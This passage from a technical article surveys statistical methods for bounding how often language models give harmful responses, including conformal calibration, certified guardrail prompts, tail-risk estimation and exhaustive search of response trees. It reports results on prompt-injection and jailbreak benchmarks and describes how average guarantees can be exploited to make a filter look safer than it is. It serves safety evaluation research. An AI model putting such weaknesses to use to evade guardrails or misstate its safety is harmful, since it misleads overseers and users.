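| Lowest target possible with 1,000 prompts | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Calibration prompts needed for a target of 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

Risk-controlling prediction sets give the stronger guarantee but block more harmless responses. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 calibration responses are harmful. Conformal risk control has to block 21 of them, and risk-controlling prediction sets have to block 26. The extra five have the lowest scores of the 26, so they are the hardest to separate from harmless responses. If harmless responses outnumber harmful ones by 20 to one in that range of scores, blocking the five also blocks about 100 harmless responses, or a tenth of the calibration set.

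When a test finds no harmful responses, a developer could exploit this difference to make an assistant appear three times as safe. For the running example's 3,000 clean prompts, conformal risk control allows a target as low as 1/3,001, or about 0.033%, while a high-probability bound gives 0.0998%, as before. But suppose the assistant's true rate without a filter is 0.1%. About one calibration set in 20 will contain no harmful responses, so the developer will leave the filter off, and users will get harmful responses at three times the promised rate. The 0.033% guarantee still holds because it covers the average over calibration sets, and the other sets produce stricter filters that bring the average down.

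An average guarantee suits a company that recalibrates every week or runs hundreds of filters, because its lucky and unlucky calibration samples offset each other. It also requires only exchangeability, while risk-controlling prediction sets require independent draws. For a single filter that will run for a year, a high-probability guarantee is closer to what most people would take "at most 1%" to mean.

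*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses conformal risk control to decide when a model that aims to be helpful should hand a decision to a more cautious model or a person. The paper describes the result as a guarantee that the long-run frequency of safety violations stays within the target rate. However, the guarantee covers only the average over calibrations, so the frequency for a single calibrated threshold can exceed the target.

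Their experiment does support the average version. They used 3,552 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of paired responses with safety labels, selecting prompts for which the more helpful response was less safe. GPT-4.1 scored the helpfulness of both responses while ignoring policy, and a rule that always picked the safer response served as the cautious party. Over 30 random splits, each with 500 prompts for calibration and 500 for evaluation, the mean safety loss stayed below the target at all six budgets, from 0.10 to 0.60. The experiment tested only choices between two finished responses, and Overman and Bayati note that free text would need its own loss functions.

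In a second experiment, on factual questions, a small model answered by default and passed questions to a larger model when it was uncertain. Cutting the permitted loss of accuracy from 25 to 5 percentage points raised the share of questions sent to the larger model from 28% to 79%.

### When tightening can raise the loss

Both methods assume that tightening the filter never raises the harm rate. This is true of the share of all prompts that get a harmful response, but not of the share of delivered responses that are harmful. Suppose a filter delivers 800 responses, eight of them harmful, which is 1%. If a tighter threshold blocks 300 of the harmless responses and none of the harmful ones, the filter delivers 500 responses and the harmful share rises to 1.6%.

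A developer can't sort some other choices, such as 20 candidate system prompts, from loose to tight before testing them.

*Conformal Risk Control* proves that if the loss can rise as the filter tightens, its rule can produce an expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum B, whatever the target. One remedy is to assign each threshold the worst loss found at that threshold or any stricter one, which makes the loss monotone. This restores the guarantee, but *Conformal Risk Control* notes that the method is effective only if the original loss was nearly monotone. If one strict setting has a high loss, every looser setting is assigned a loss at least that high.

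*Learn then Test* (2021), also by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, drops the assumption and treats each setting as a separate hypothesis to test:

1. Fix a list of candidate settings before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each candidate, calculate how likely a result at least as good as the observed one would be if its true rate were exactly α.
3. Certify the candidates for which that probability is small enough, after a correction for the number of tests.
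4. Deploy any certified candidate, for example the one that blocks the fewest harmless responses.

The correction ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every certified candidate meets the target. The developer can therefore choose any of them, even if the choice is based on the same calibration data.

The correction can make the test much stricter. With 20 candidates, the union bound again leaves each an error allowance of 0.25%. At a target of 1%, a candidate can then have at most one harmful pass in 1,000, because a filter with a true rate of 1% would have two or fewer with probability 0.27%, which exceeds the allowance.

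A less conservative version tests the candidates in an order fixed beforehand, each at the full 5%, and stops at the first one that fails. An unsafe candidate can be certified only if the first unsafe one in the list passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance. Each candidate can have four harmful passes, as in the single-threshold case, but one early failure ends the search even if later candidates are safe. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tests a grid of 200 thresholds this way, starting from the strictest.

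### Choosing a system prompt

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) used these methods to choose system prompts in *Prompt Risk Control*, which first appeared in 2023. Their chatbot was Flan-T5-XXL, an 11.3-billion-parameter model far weaker than current assistants. They wrote 20 candidate system prompts and collected responses to 3,500 user queries from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. The classifier Detoxify scored toxicity, and another model scored helpfulness.

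A system prompt qualified if, with 95% confidence, at least 92.5% of responses had a toxicity score of no more than 0.05. The prompt with the highest average helpfulness exceeded this limit on held-out queries. With that prompt, the response at the 92.5th percentile of toxicity advised a user who wanted to kill everyone on a roller coaster to plant a bomb on it. The most helpful qualifying prompt met the limit, and with it the model refused the same request. Both prompts were generic instructions to be friendly and informative, and neither mentioned safety, so a developer could hardly have predicted the difference by reading them.

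The test set no limit on toxicity for 7.5% of responses, which is a very weak requirement for a modern assistant. The bound also depended on future queries resembling the validation set, although Zollo and colleagues added a correction for when they don't.

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* applies the same idea to the filter itself. A general-purpose language model reads each input and answers "block" or "allow", so the developer has no score to put a threshold on and can adjust only the model's instructions. The target α limits the share of attacks the filter misses.

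CPS, one of the two procedures the paper proposes, uses an automatic prompt optimiser to write 20 versions of the instructions from training data. It then computes a Clopper–Pearson bound for each version on separate certification data, with the error allowance split 20 ways. Of the versions with a bound below α, it picks the one that lets through the largest number of harmless inputs.

In each of the search's 20 rounds, CRISP uses a language model to rewrite the best certified instructions to block fewer harmless inputs, and the safest uncertified ones to catch more attacks. Because each rewrite depends on earlier certificates, CRISP accesses the certification data only through a procedure related to Thresholdout. When the certification data don't support the training estimate, this procedure releases a rounded figure, whereas Thresholdout releases a noisy one.

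The table gives results on two sets of prompt-injection attacks, which hide instructions in a text to take control of a model. The instructions are in documents in BIPIA and in user messages in Deepset. Each cell shows the percentage of attacks missed, then the percentage of harmless inputs blocked, on test data that neither procedure had used. The confidence level was 90%.

| Model acting as filter | Target | CPS, BIPIA | CRISP, BIPIA | CPS, Deepset | CRISP, Deepset |
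|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 6 / 16 | 2 / 42 | none certified | 2 / 17 |
| | 20% | 12 / 14 | 11 / 14 | 5 / 3 | 13 / 5 |
| | 30% | 25 / 12 | 20 / 14 | 16 / 4 | 11 / 4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10% | none certified | 1 / 22 | none certified | 4 / 6 |
| | 20% | none certified | 14 / 15 | 9 / 1 | 5 / 1 |
| | 30% | 17 / 14 | 18 / 11 | 15 / 0 | 9 / 0 |

All the certified versions met their targets on the test data. CRISP found a version to certify in all 12 settings, while CPS found none in four of them. But with GPT-4o mini on BIPIA, lowering CRISP's target from 20% to 10% raised the share of harmless inputs blocked from 14% to 42%. The same model with its original, unoptimised instructions blocked only 10% of harmless inputs but missed 60% of attacks.

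Small certification sets are part of the reason a filter has to be stricter than its target rate. Deepset provided only 149 attacks for certification. With the error allowance split 20 ways, a version of the filter could miss at most five of them (3.4%) to be certified at a 10% miss rate. BIPIA provided 903, so a version could miss about 67 (7.4%).

The targets are also much looser than the 0.1% in the running example, although they measure something different. If 1% of inputs are attacks and the filter misses 10% of those, attacks that get through make up 0.1% of all inputs. But if ordinary inputs resembled the benchmark's harmless ones, a filter that blocks 14% of harmless inputs would reject almost 139,000 harmless requests in every million inputs, which few products could tolerate.

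Two further tests, on filters that read the assistant's responses, used only the 30% target. For leaks of a confidential system prompt, CPS missed 21% and blocked 22% of harmless responses, while CRISP missed 8% and blocked 40%. For disclosures of private personal data, CPS missed 15% and CRISP missed 22%, and neither blocked more than 4% of harmless responses.

One split of the data is weak evidence for a guarantee about repeated draws, so the paper also reports results for CRISP on 50 random splits of BIPIA, with GPT-4o mini as the filter. At a 20% target, CRISP certified a version in 49 splits, and all 49 met the target. At 30%, all 50 did. The guarantee requires only 90% of splits to meet the target. The average miss rates were 9% and 15%, about half the targets, so CRISP probably blocked more harmless inputs than it needed to.

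In another test, an attacker could try up to 100 variants of each of 30 attacks. The version certified at 10% let through at least one variant for no more than 7% of the attacks, compared with 80% for instructions from an ordinary optimiser. According to the paper, the certificate doesn't cover repeated attempts. The sample is also small, and two successes in 30 attacks give an upper bound of about 20% on the success rate.

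### Limiting the worst responses

An average loss can hide a few highly toxic responses. Suppose 990 of 1,000 responses have a toxicity score of 0 and ten have a score of 0.8. The average is 0.008. The limit in *Prompt Risk Control*, which is based on the 92.5th percentile score, would be 0 and miss the ten toxic responses. The average over the worst 5% of responses is 0.16, and over the worst 1% it is 0.8. Statisticians call this kind of tail average the conditional value at risk.

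Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, set a threshold to control it. Their method works as follows:

1. For each calibration prompt, sample several responses from the model.
2. Have people rate all of them, and have an automatic classifier score them as well.
3. For each threshold on the classifier's score, keep the responses below it and record the worst human rating among them.
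4. Estimate the tail average of these worst ratings at each threshold, and add a margin for sampling error.
5. Starting from the strictest threshold, loosen it until the estimate plus margin exceeds α, as with risk-controlling prediction sets.

After deployment, the system samples several responses to each new prompt and sends one that scores below the threshold. If none does, it declines to answer. People rate responses only during calibration, and the guarantee holds no matter how much the classifier disagrees with their ratings. More disagreement makes the threshold stricter, so the system refuses more often or samples more responses. Chen and colleagues point out that without refusals, the computation needed for deployment could grow without limit as α approaches zero.

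They say their method gives finite-sample guarantees, but their main theorem holds only as the number of calibration prompts goes to infinity, because the margin comes from a normal approximation. This approximation can be poor for tail averages, since the worst 1% of 1,000 prompts contains only ten values. They also describe more conservative margins that avoid the approximation by using bounds on the whole distribution of ratings.

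Tail averages add no information beyond the rate of harmful responses when the judge labels each response only "harmful" or "harmless". If 0.1% of responses are harmful, the average over the worst 5% is 0.1% divided by 5%, or 2%, so a limit on either number is also a limit on the other. Tail averages are useful when severity varies and a developer wants to treat one set of bomb-making instructions differently from a hundred rude remarks.

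### Filtering while the model writes

The filters described so far judge whole inputs or finished responses. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) checks a response while the model is still writing it. A guardrail model, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text, scores the response at the end of each claim, usually a sentence or a line. If the score for "safe" doesn't exceed the scores for the unsafe categories by a set margin, the system deletes the claim and has the model write it again. If the model gets stuck, the system adds random noise to the model's internal memory of the text to make a different claim more likely.

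The method provides two certificates. The first bounds the average risk for a fixed group of settings. Because risk is a graded score here, this certificate uses the lower of two bounds designed for averages of scores between 0 and 1. The second follows Learn then Test and finds which of several settings keep the risk below a target.

Kang and colleagues tested two Llama 3.1 models on harmful requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, adding strings of text that an optimiser had tuned to break each model's refusals. Every certified setting kept the measured risk below the 10% target, and a larger margin lowered it further. Generating ten responses and picking the safest took more than 40 seconds per request. Claim-by-claim checking had a lower measured risk and took about seven seconds, or under five when the guardrail reused its earlier computations.

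The certificate bounds the guardrail's own estimate that a response is unsafe, rather than actual harm. The same guardrail also determines which claims the model has to rewrite, and rewriting continues until the response passes. The harmful responses that remain are therefore mostly ones the guardrail fails to detect, and their risk scores will be low even if people would find them dangerous. Bounding actual harm would require an independent judge, and preferably human labels. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the quality of the classifier that defines risk, but not that using the same classifier to select claims for rewriting makes the problem worse.

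They also report nothing about harmless requests. All their test prompts were harmful requests, so a system that refused everything would have scored perfectly. Comparing certified filters requires knowing what share of harmless responses each one blocks at the same target rate, and of these studies, only the work on CPS and CRISP reports it.

### When no threshold can meet the target

Kotte asks whether a target is reachable before asking how to reach it. His measure is the risk among the responses that a system delivers, and he shows that it forces a minimum share of blocked responses. Let μ be the average loss without a filter, M the largest possible loss, and p the share of responses delivered. Delivered responses contribute at most αp to the overall average, and blocked ones would have contributed at most M(1 − p). So

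$$\mu \le \alpha p + M(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad 1 - p \ge \frac{\mu - \alpha}{M - \alpha}$$

With yes/no labels, M is 1. If half the responses to a set of adversarial prompts are harmful and the target is 1%, any filter must block at least 49.5% of the responses, regardless of the statistical method or the size of the calibration set. A filter that scored every harmful response above every harmless one would need to block only that many. Real filters have to block more because they score some harmless responses above harmful ones.

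On ordinary traffic, an assistant with a harmful-response rate of 2% can reach a 1% rate among delivered responses by blocking only about 1% of its responses, if the filter blocks only harmful ones. If the filter's scores are unrelated to harm, blocking any share of responses leaves the rate among delivered ones at 2%, so the only valid choice is to deliver nothing. The same filter could meet a 1% target for harmful responses delivered as a share of all prompts by blocking half of all responses. A claim that a filter "meets 1%" should therefore specify which of the two rates is meant.

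Kotte tested the theory on errors in structured tasks, such as extracting names from text and answering factual questions, not on harmful responses. He combined six open models, eight datasets and six confidence scores into 716 configurations. At targets of up to 20%, a calibration method based on Hoeffding's inequality certified 51 configurations, and one that uses the observed variance certified 72. A method based on betting, like the confidence sequence described earlier, certified 80, which still left about nine in ten uncertified.

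Most of the failures follow from the formula. On one set of factual questions the models were wrong 80% of the time, so a 10% target would have required them to withhold at least 78% of their answers. On a task that converts text to a fixed data format, the average loss was only 3%, and the formula requires no blocking. Kotte works alone and has published only a preprint, but the algebra is elementary, as he says, and the formula is easy to verify. It gives developers a quick check before they calibrate anything, since they only need to measure the unfiltered rate on some held-out prompts.

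Calibrated thresholds did better than hand-picked rules, which missed their targets in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings, but only when they were calibrated on the right data. When Kotte applied a fixed threshold to a different dataset, it missed its target in 14 of 16 cases.

The size of the calibration set also limits what even an excellent filter can guarantee. To keep harmful passes to one in a million, a developer would need 999,999 labelled prompts for the average guarantee and about three times as many for the high-probability one.

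## Estimating rates too small to observe in a test

At a million prompts a day, a harmful-response rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 harmful responses a day. A developer might accept 1,000 rude remarks but not 1,000 sets of weapon instructions. For the worst harms, the developer would want to make a claim about the whole deployment, such as that there will probably be no such responses this year. The table shows what such claims require at 95% confidence, assuming the assistant gets a million independent prompts a day from the tested distribution.

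| Claim about the deployment | Highest rate allowed | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| One harmful response a day on average | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| A 95% chance of a day with none | 1 in 19.5 million | 58 million |
| A 95% chance of a year with none | 1 in 7.1 billion | 21 billion |

If a model gives harmful responses at a rate r, the chance that N deployment prompts produce none is about e^(−Nr), which is 95% when Nr is 0.051. Ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence takes about 3/r tests with no harmful responses, or about 58 tests for every deployment prompt. The developer's 3,000 tests without a harmful response are therefore enough to claim a 95% chance of no harmful responses over only about the next 51 prompts.

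### The same limit in safety-critical software

Engineers who build software for dangerous machines faced this problem long before language models existed. In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli at NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing could not establish the reliability such software needs. They reached the same conclusion for fault-tolerant software, which relies on separately written versions failing independently. They also found that reliability growth models could not remove the need for excessive testing.

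Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that developers of the most critical software usually don't rigorously demonstrate that it meets its numerical targets. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled that their discussions began with a requirement that some safety-critical systems have a probability of failure below one in a billion per hour or per cycle. By the rule of three, showing this for an hourly rate takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 342 years. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

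A developer can send a language model millions of prompts in a short time. A test can also record more than pass or fail, because the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The methods below use these probabilities, and each needs an assumption that a pass-or-fail test doesn't.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

If 1,000 prompts produce no harmful response, their elicitation probabilities still differ. One prompt may have a chance of one in a billion and another a chance of one in 200. Jones and colleagues use the highest of these probabilities to forecast what a much larger number of prompts will bring. Their method has four steps:

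1. Draw m prompts from the prompt distribution and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher.
4. Extend the line to shares smaller than 1/m, such as one prompt in 100,000.

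The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, for which the logarithm of the share S(ψ) of prompts above a score ψ is close to linear:

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

If one prompt in n has an elicitation probability above Q(n), then −ln Q(n) shrinks as a power of n.

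Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. With ten times as many prompts, the exponent moves a third closer to zero, from −6 to −4. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be −2.67 for one prompt in 10,000 and −1.78 for one in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would then produce a harmful response about 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the riskiest of the 1,000 tested.

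The forecast is sensitive to the few prompts with the highest values. If the one-in-1,000 value were 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for one prompt in 100,000 would fall fiftyfold, from 1.7% to 0.034%.

For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured elicitation probabilities on two Claude models and the base models behind them, mostly by computing the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or of a key word in it. This takes only one run of the model per query, but it leaves out all other wordings of the same instructions. They made forecasts from at most 1,000 queries and compared them with the results on up to 90,000 further queries, or up to 500,000 for the chance of any harmful response. Their baseline fitted a normal curve to all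 the scores, while their own method fitted a line to the ten highest.

The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into multiples. A 50-fold error means that the forecast was typically 50 times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Error of the ten-score fit | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the later queries | 50-fold | 250-fold |
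| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability (0.1 to 0.9) | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful response, from 1,000 queries | 20-fold | 320-fold |

For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If that figure and the 50-fold average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average factor of at least 3,000. The ten-score fit underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

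The forecasts were much closer, within a factor of about 1.5 on average, in a smaller experiment in which Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries. But 100 samples can hardly measure a probability below 1%, so large errors were probably less likely. They also tested whether the forecasts could guide the choice between a cheap and an expensive model for writing attack prompts. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79% of the time.

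This method gives a forecast rather than a bound. A 95% upper bound is too low in at most 5% of repeated tests, while these forecasts were too low in about a third of cases. They also have no margin of error, which Jones and colleagues list as future work. A developer could use such a forecast to decide where to look for problems, but could not claim 95% confidence in it.

The method also assumes that the riskiest prompts in a large deployment continue the trend of the riskiest prompts in the test. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains a phrase that always gets a harmful response, while the elicitation probabilities of the other prompts tail off smoothly. A sample of 1,000 prompts misses the phrase 99% of the time, and the fitted line then doesn't account for it.

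The prompt distribution has to be the same in the test and in deployment, so the forecasts don't cover attackers who adjust their prompts to the model. The deployments in the experiments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the tests. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation, but checking this would be too expensive.

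### Estimating a tiny probability directly

Wu and Hilton posed the more basic problem of estimating the probability of an output so rare that random sampling would almost certainly never produce it. They called this low probability estimation and studied two kinds of methods for it.

Importance sampling draws prompts from a different distribution q, under which the rare output is more common, and corrects for the change. If d(x) is the density ratio, meaning how many times likelier the prompt x is under D than under q, then

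$$r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\,[\,d(x)\,p(x)\,]$$

Suppose the developer suspects that one kind of prompt leads to harmful responses and writes a rule that draws it 10,000 times as often as D does. On 3,000 test prompts drawn by this rule, the assistant gives 30 harmful responses, all to that kind of prompt. Each counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, so the estimated rate is 30/10,000 divided by 3,000, or one in a million. An ordinary test would need about a million prompts to produce one such response. But if the assistant also fails on a kind of prompt that the rule almost never draws, the test will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low.

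The other kind of method, activation extrapolation, records the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) on ordinary prompts and extrapolates from their distribution, so the tester doesn't need to find a failing prompt. In the best version, the tester splits each prompt's activations into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part. With 65,536 prompts, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the tester counts how many would produce the rare output. This works to the extent that the two parts are independent.

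Wu and Hilton tried these methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare output was a single chosen token with a true probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they had measured by running 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling tended to do best. Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation because it might work where nobody can find a failing input, the case that worries developers most.

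Wu and Hilton scored estimates of these small probabilities with the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, so before scoring they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer who doesn't know the true probability can't make that adjustment.

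*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces this measure with one that stays finite at zero. An adjustable parameter, α, sets how heavily the new measure penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5 the two count about equally, and higher values penalize underestimates more. An estimator still gets its best score by reporting the true probability.

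They also built a new estimator that breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be the last of six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the step before. The estimator starts with a population of activations and keeps the ones that come closest to producing the target token. It then copies those, varies the copies at random, and repeats the selection with a stricter threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round.

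On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, the best estimator depended on how heavily the scoring penalized underestimates. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, the new estimator scored best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. Wu and Hilton's activation method scored best when underestimates counted much more, because it tends to overestimate. Their importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

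Parulekar and Liu suggest that auditors of catastrophic risks may prefer the method that tends to overestimate. That seems reasonable for choosing between estimators, but an estimator that is usually too high doesn't give a bound, because nothing limits how often it is too low. The new estimator was far too low for some tokens, mostly because its assumed distribution of activations didn't match the real one in the tails.

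The benchmark's setting is also very different from a chat assistant's. It covers one token from a tiny model at temperature 0, whereas a harmful response is a long text that can take countless forms. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* comes closer. It alters a model's activations to make the model less safe, samples full responses from the altered model, and reweights them to estimate how often the original model would give harmful ones. Each estimate applies to a single query.

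### Adding up the harmful responses to one prompt

A single sampled response reveals very little about how often a model responds harmfully to a prompt. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes et al., 2026) examined four small open models that refused all 100 harmful requests in a benchmark when they always chose the most probable next token. The researchers then followed the other likely continuations and added up the probability of the harmful ones. The total was 0.4% for two Qwen models and 21.1% for a Mistral model.

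Nazeri and colleagues search the tree of possible responses for harmful ones. The tree branches at every token, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities along its path. The search goes first to branches that are both probable and likely to turn harmful. To judge which branches are likely to turn harmful, the researchers collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses from an unrestricted model and subtract the average activations of the harmless group from those of the harmful group. The search favours branches whose activations point in the resulting direction.

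When the judge labels a partial response harmful, the search adds the probability of that whole branch to its total, because every continuation of a harmful text also counts as harmful. If the direction guides the search poorly, the search misses more harmful responses, and the lower bound on the elicitation probability is looser but still correct.

One experiment used a prompt asking Phi-4, a Microsoft model, for the ingredients of an explosive, and judged the responses with a list of three chemical names. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found nothing harmful at any setting, which gave a 95% interval from zero to about 26%. The search proved that the probability was above zero at eight of the ten settings, but the highest lower limit was 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. If that were the true probability and a million people sent this exact prompt every day, there would be one harmful answer about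 every 90,000 years. For a similar prompt to a small Llama model, the highest lower limit was 6 × 10⁻⁷, or about one harmful answer every two days at the same volume.

Neither result means that the model is safe on that prompt, because a lower limit adds up only the harm that the search has found, and the unexplored branches might contain much more. A lower limit of 20% would prove that a prompt is dangerous, but a lower limit of zero, or of 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, would be consistent with an elicitation probability of 90%. To prove safety, a method has to treat every branch as harmful until it has checked it.

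### Upper and lower limits together

*BEAVER* also explores the tree of responses, but it tracks how much probability it has confirmed as harmless, how much it has confirmed as harmful, and how much is undecided. These three amounts add up to 100%. If 70% is confirmed harmless and 12% confirmed harmful, the remaining 18% could be either, so the elicitation probability lies between 12% and 30%.

At each step, *BEAVER* takes the most probable undecided text. If the text is a complete response, the judge labels it. If not, one run of the model gives the probability of every possible next token, and adding each token to the text makes a new undecided text. The limits can only tighten and are correct whenever the user stops. The paper proves that no other order of exploration would resolve every text above a given probability with fewer runs of the model.

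The researchers tested five open models with up to 70 billion parameters. For each task, they gave each model 300 prompts, each combining a request with a system prompt written to encourage bad behaviour. They called a prompt risky if its elicitation probability was above 10% and safe otherwise. They left a prompt undecided when 10% lay between the limits. The table gives their results for toxic continuations of up to 32 tokens.

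| Model | Average limits on the elicitation probability | Proved risky | Proved safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9%–32% | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21%–43% | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61%–99.6% | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68%–97% | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76%–98% | 279 | 1 | 20 |

A verifier that sampled whole responses with the same budget proved far fewer prompts risky (for example, 52 for Gemma and four for Qwen3-30B). Sampling is inefficient here because it keeps drawing the same likely responses, and repeats add no probability to the total.

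The average gap between the upper and lower limits is between 21 and 39 percentage points, even for texts of at most 32 tokens. To prove that a prompt's elicitation probability is below 0.1%, *BEAVER* would have to leave less than 0.1% of the probability undecided. That looks out of reach for a chat assistant's usual answers because the number of plausible texts grows very quickly with length, which the paper lists as a limitation. The method works well for proving danger and can prove moderate safety on short responses, but it can't yet support a claim like the developer's.

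The guarantees also hold only at temperature 1 and for a judge that always gives the same label to the same text. The user needs the model's next-token probabilities, which most companies don't offer to outsiders. The method takes only about two minutes of computing per prompt.

### From single prompts to a distribution

Per-prompt results can support a statement about a whole prompt distribution D. *BEAVER* draws prompts independently from D, verifies each one and counts those it proves risky. This count follows the same statistics as a count of harmful responses, so the Clopper–Pearson method gives a lower limit on the share of D that is risky. Undecided prompts count as not risky, which can only lower the estimate.

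For Llama-3.3-70B, 155 of the 300 prompts about writing code were risky, so the share of risky prompts is at least 46% with 95% confidence. For toxic text, the lower limits were 14% for Qwen3-4B, 26% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and between 83% and 90% for the other three models. All these prompts were adversarial, so the figures don't apply to ordinary traffic.

The same results give an upper limit if every prompt that *BEAVER* has not proved safe is counted as risky. For Qwen3-4B on toxic text, there are 158 such prompts, and the Clopper–Pearson method then puts the risky share at no more than about 58%. Combining this with the lower limit puts the share between 14% and 58%. Most of that range comes from the undecided prompts, and drawing more prompts wouldn't remove that part.

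A lower limit on the risky share also gives a lower limit on the harmful-response rate. In the distribution on leaked email addresses, at least 42% of the prompts were risky for every model, so at least 4.2% of all responses contain a leaked address.

Models that reason before they answer complicate this approach because the reasoning text is long. *BEAVER* sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each of ten prompts per task and verified only the answer that followed each chain. When the code drafted in the reasoning was secure, the final answer was still risky for 22% of the chains from one model and 49% of those from another. Judging safety from the reasoning alone would miss these cases.

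### How many responses until an unsafe one

A user who presses "retry" cares how many safe responses are likely to come before the first unsafe one. If each response to a prompt has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, there is about a 90% chance that the first 105 are all safe. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) predict such a number for each new prompt, aiming for that many responses to all be safe 90% of the time. They borrowed the approach from medical survival studies, in which many patients are still alive when the study ends, just as many prompts have produced nothing unsafe when the sampling budget runs out.

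Their procedure works as follows:

1. Sample 500 responses to each training prompt, and train a model to predict how long a new prompt will take to produce an unsafe response.
2. Take a separate set of calibration prompts. For each one, decide at random, before seeing any response, whether to skip it or to sample up to the predicted number of responses, subject to a cap. Prompts that need many samples have a lower chance of selection.
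3. Weight each selected prompt by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that the selected prompts stand in for the skipped ones.
4. Estimate how often an unsafe response arrives before the predicted number, and choose the least cautious predictions for which that happens at most 10% of the time.

Afterwards, computing a bound for a new prompt takes one run of the prediction model and no sampled responses. The guarantee holds even if successive responses to the same prompt depend on each other, as they may when a user asks for another answer in the same chat. The prompts must be independent draws from one distribution.

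Davidov and colleagues tested the method on a small Llama model. They generated about 30 million responses to 99,442 sentence openings from a toxicity dataset and used an automatic classifier to identify toxic responses. The calibrated bounds covered close to 90% of prompts at every sampling budget, while a simpler way of allocating samples gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

The 90% is an average over all prompts. If 2% of prompts concern self-harm and the bound fails for every one of them, the overall figure can still be 90%. Davidov and colleagues warn that a developer can't pick out the prompts with especially high bounds and assume that 90% of those bounds hold. A developer who removed a product's other safety checks for such prompts would make this mistake.

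The formal guarantee is also weaker than the target. With n calibration prompts, a largest weight of γ and a tolerated chance δ of an unlucky calibration set, the theorem subtracts

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\gamma^2+5}{n}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

from the 90%. With about 19,900 calibration prompts, as in the experiment, and δ at 5%, this is 3.2 percentage points if γ is 1. If γ is 10, it is 17.6 points, and the guaranteed coverage falls to about 72%. The weight reaches 10 when the cap on responses per prompt is ten times the average budget.

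The penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, like the margin in Hoeffding's inequality. Even if every weight equaled 1, a developer who wanted the bound to fail for no more than about one prompt in 1,000 would need more than 20 million calibration prompts to reduce the penalty to 0.1 percentage points.

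## Applying a bound to different or changing traffic

The developer's 3,000 clean tests bound the harmful-response rate at 0.0998% for prompts from the tested source. Real users may send a different mix, either because the developer tested on a benchmark or because people's habits have changed since the developer saved the log. In the cases below, people ask for different things but don't try to get around the assistant's safeguards.

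Let Q be the tested distribution and P the real traffic, with harmful-response rates r_Q and r_P. The model, its settings and the judge stay the same, so each prompt keeps its elicitation probability p(x) and only the mix of prompts changes. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

### Why a clean test alone puts no limit on other traffic

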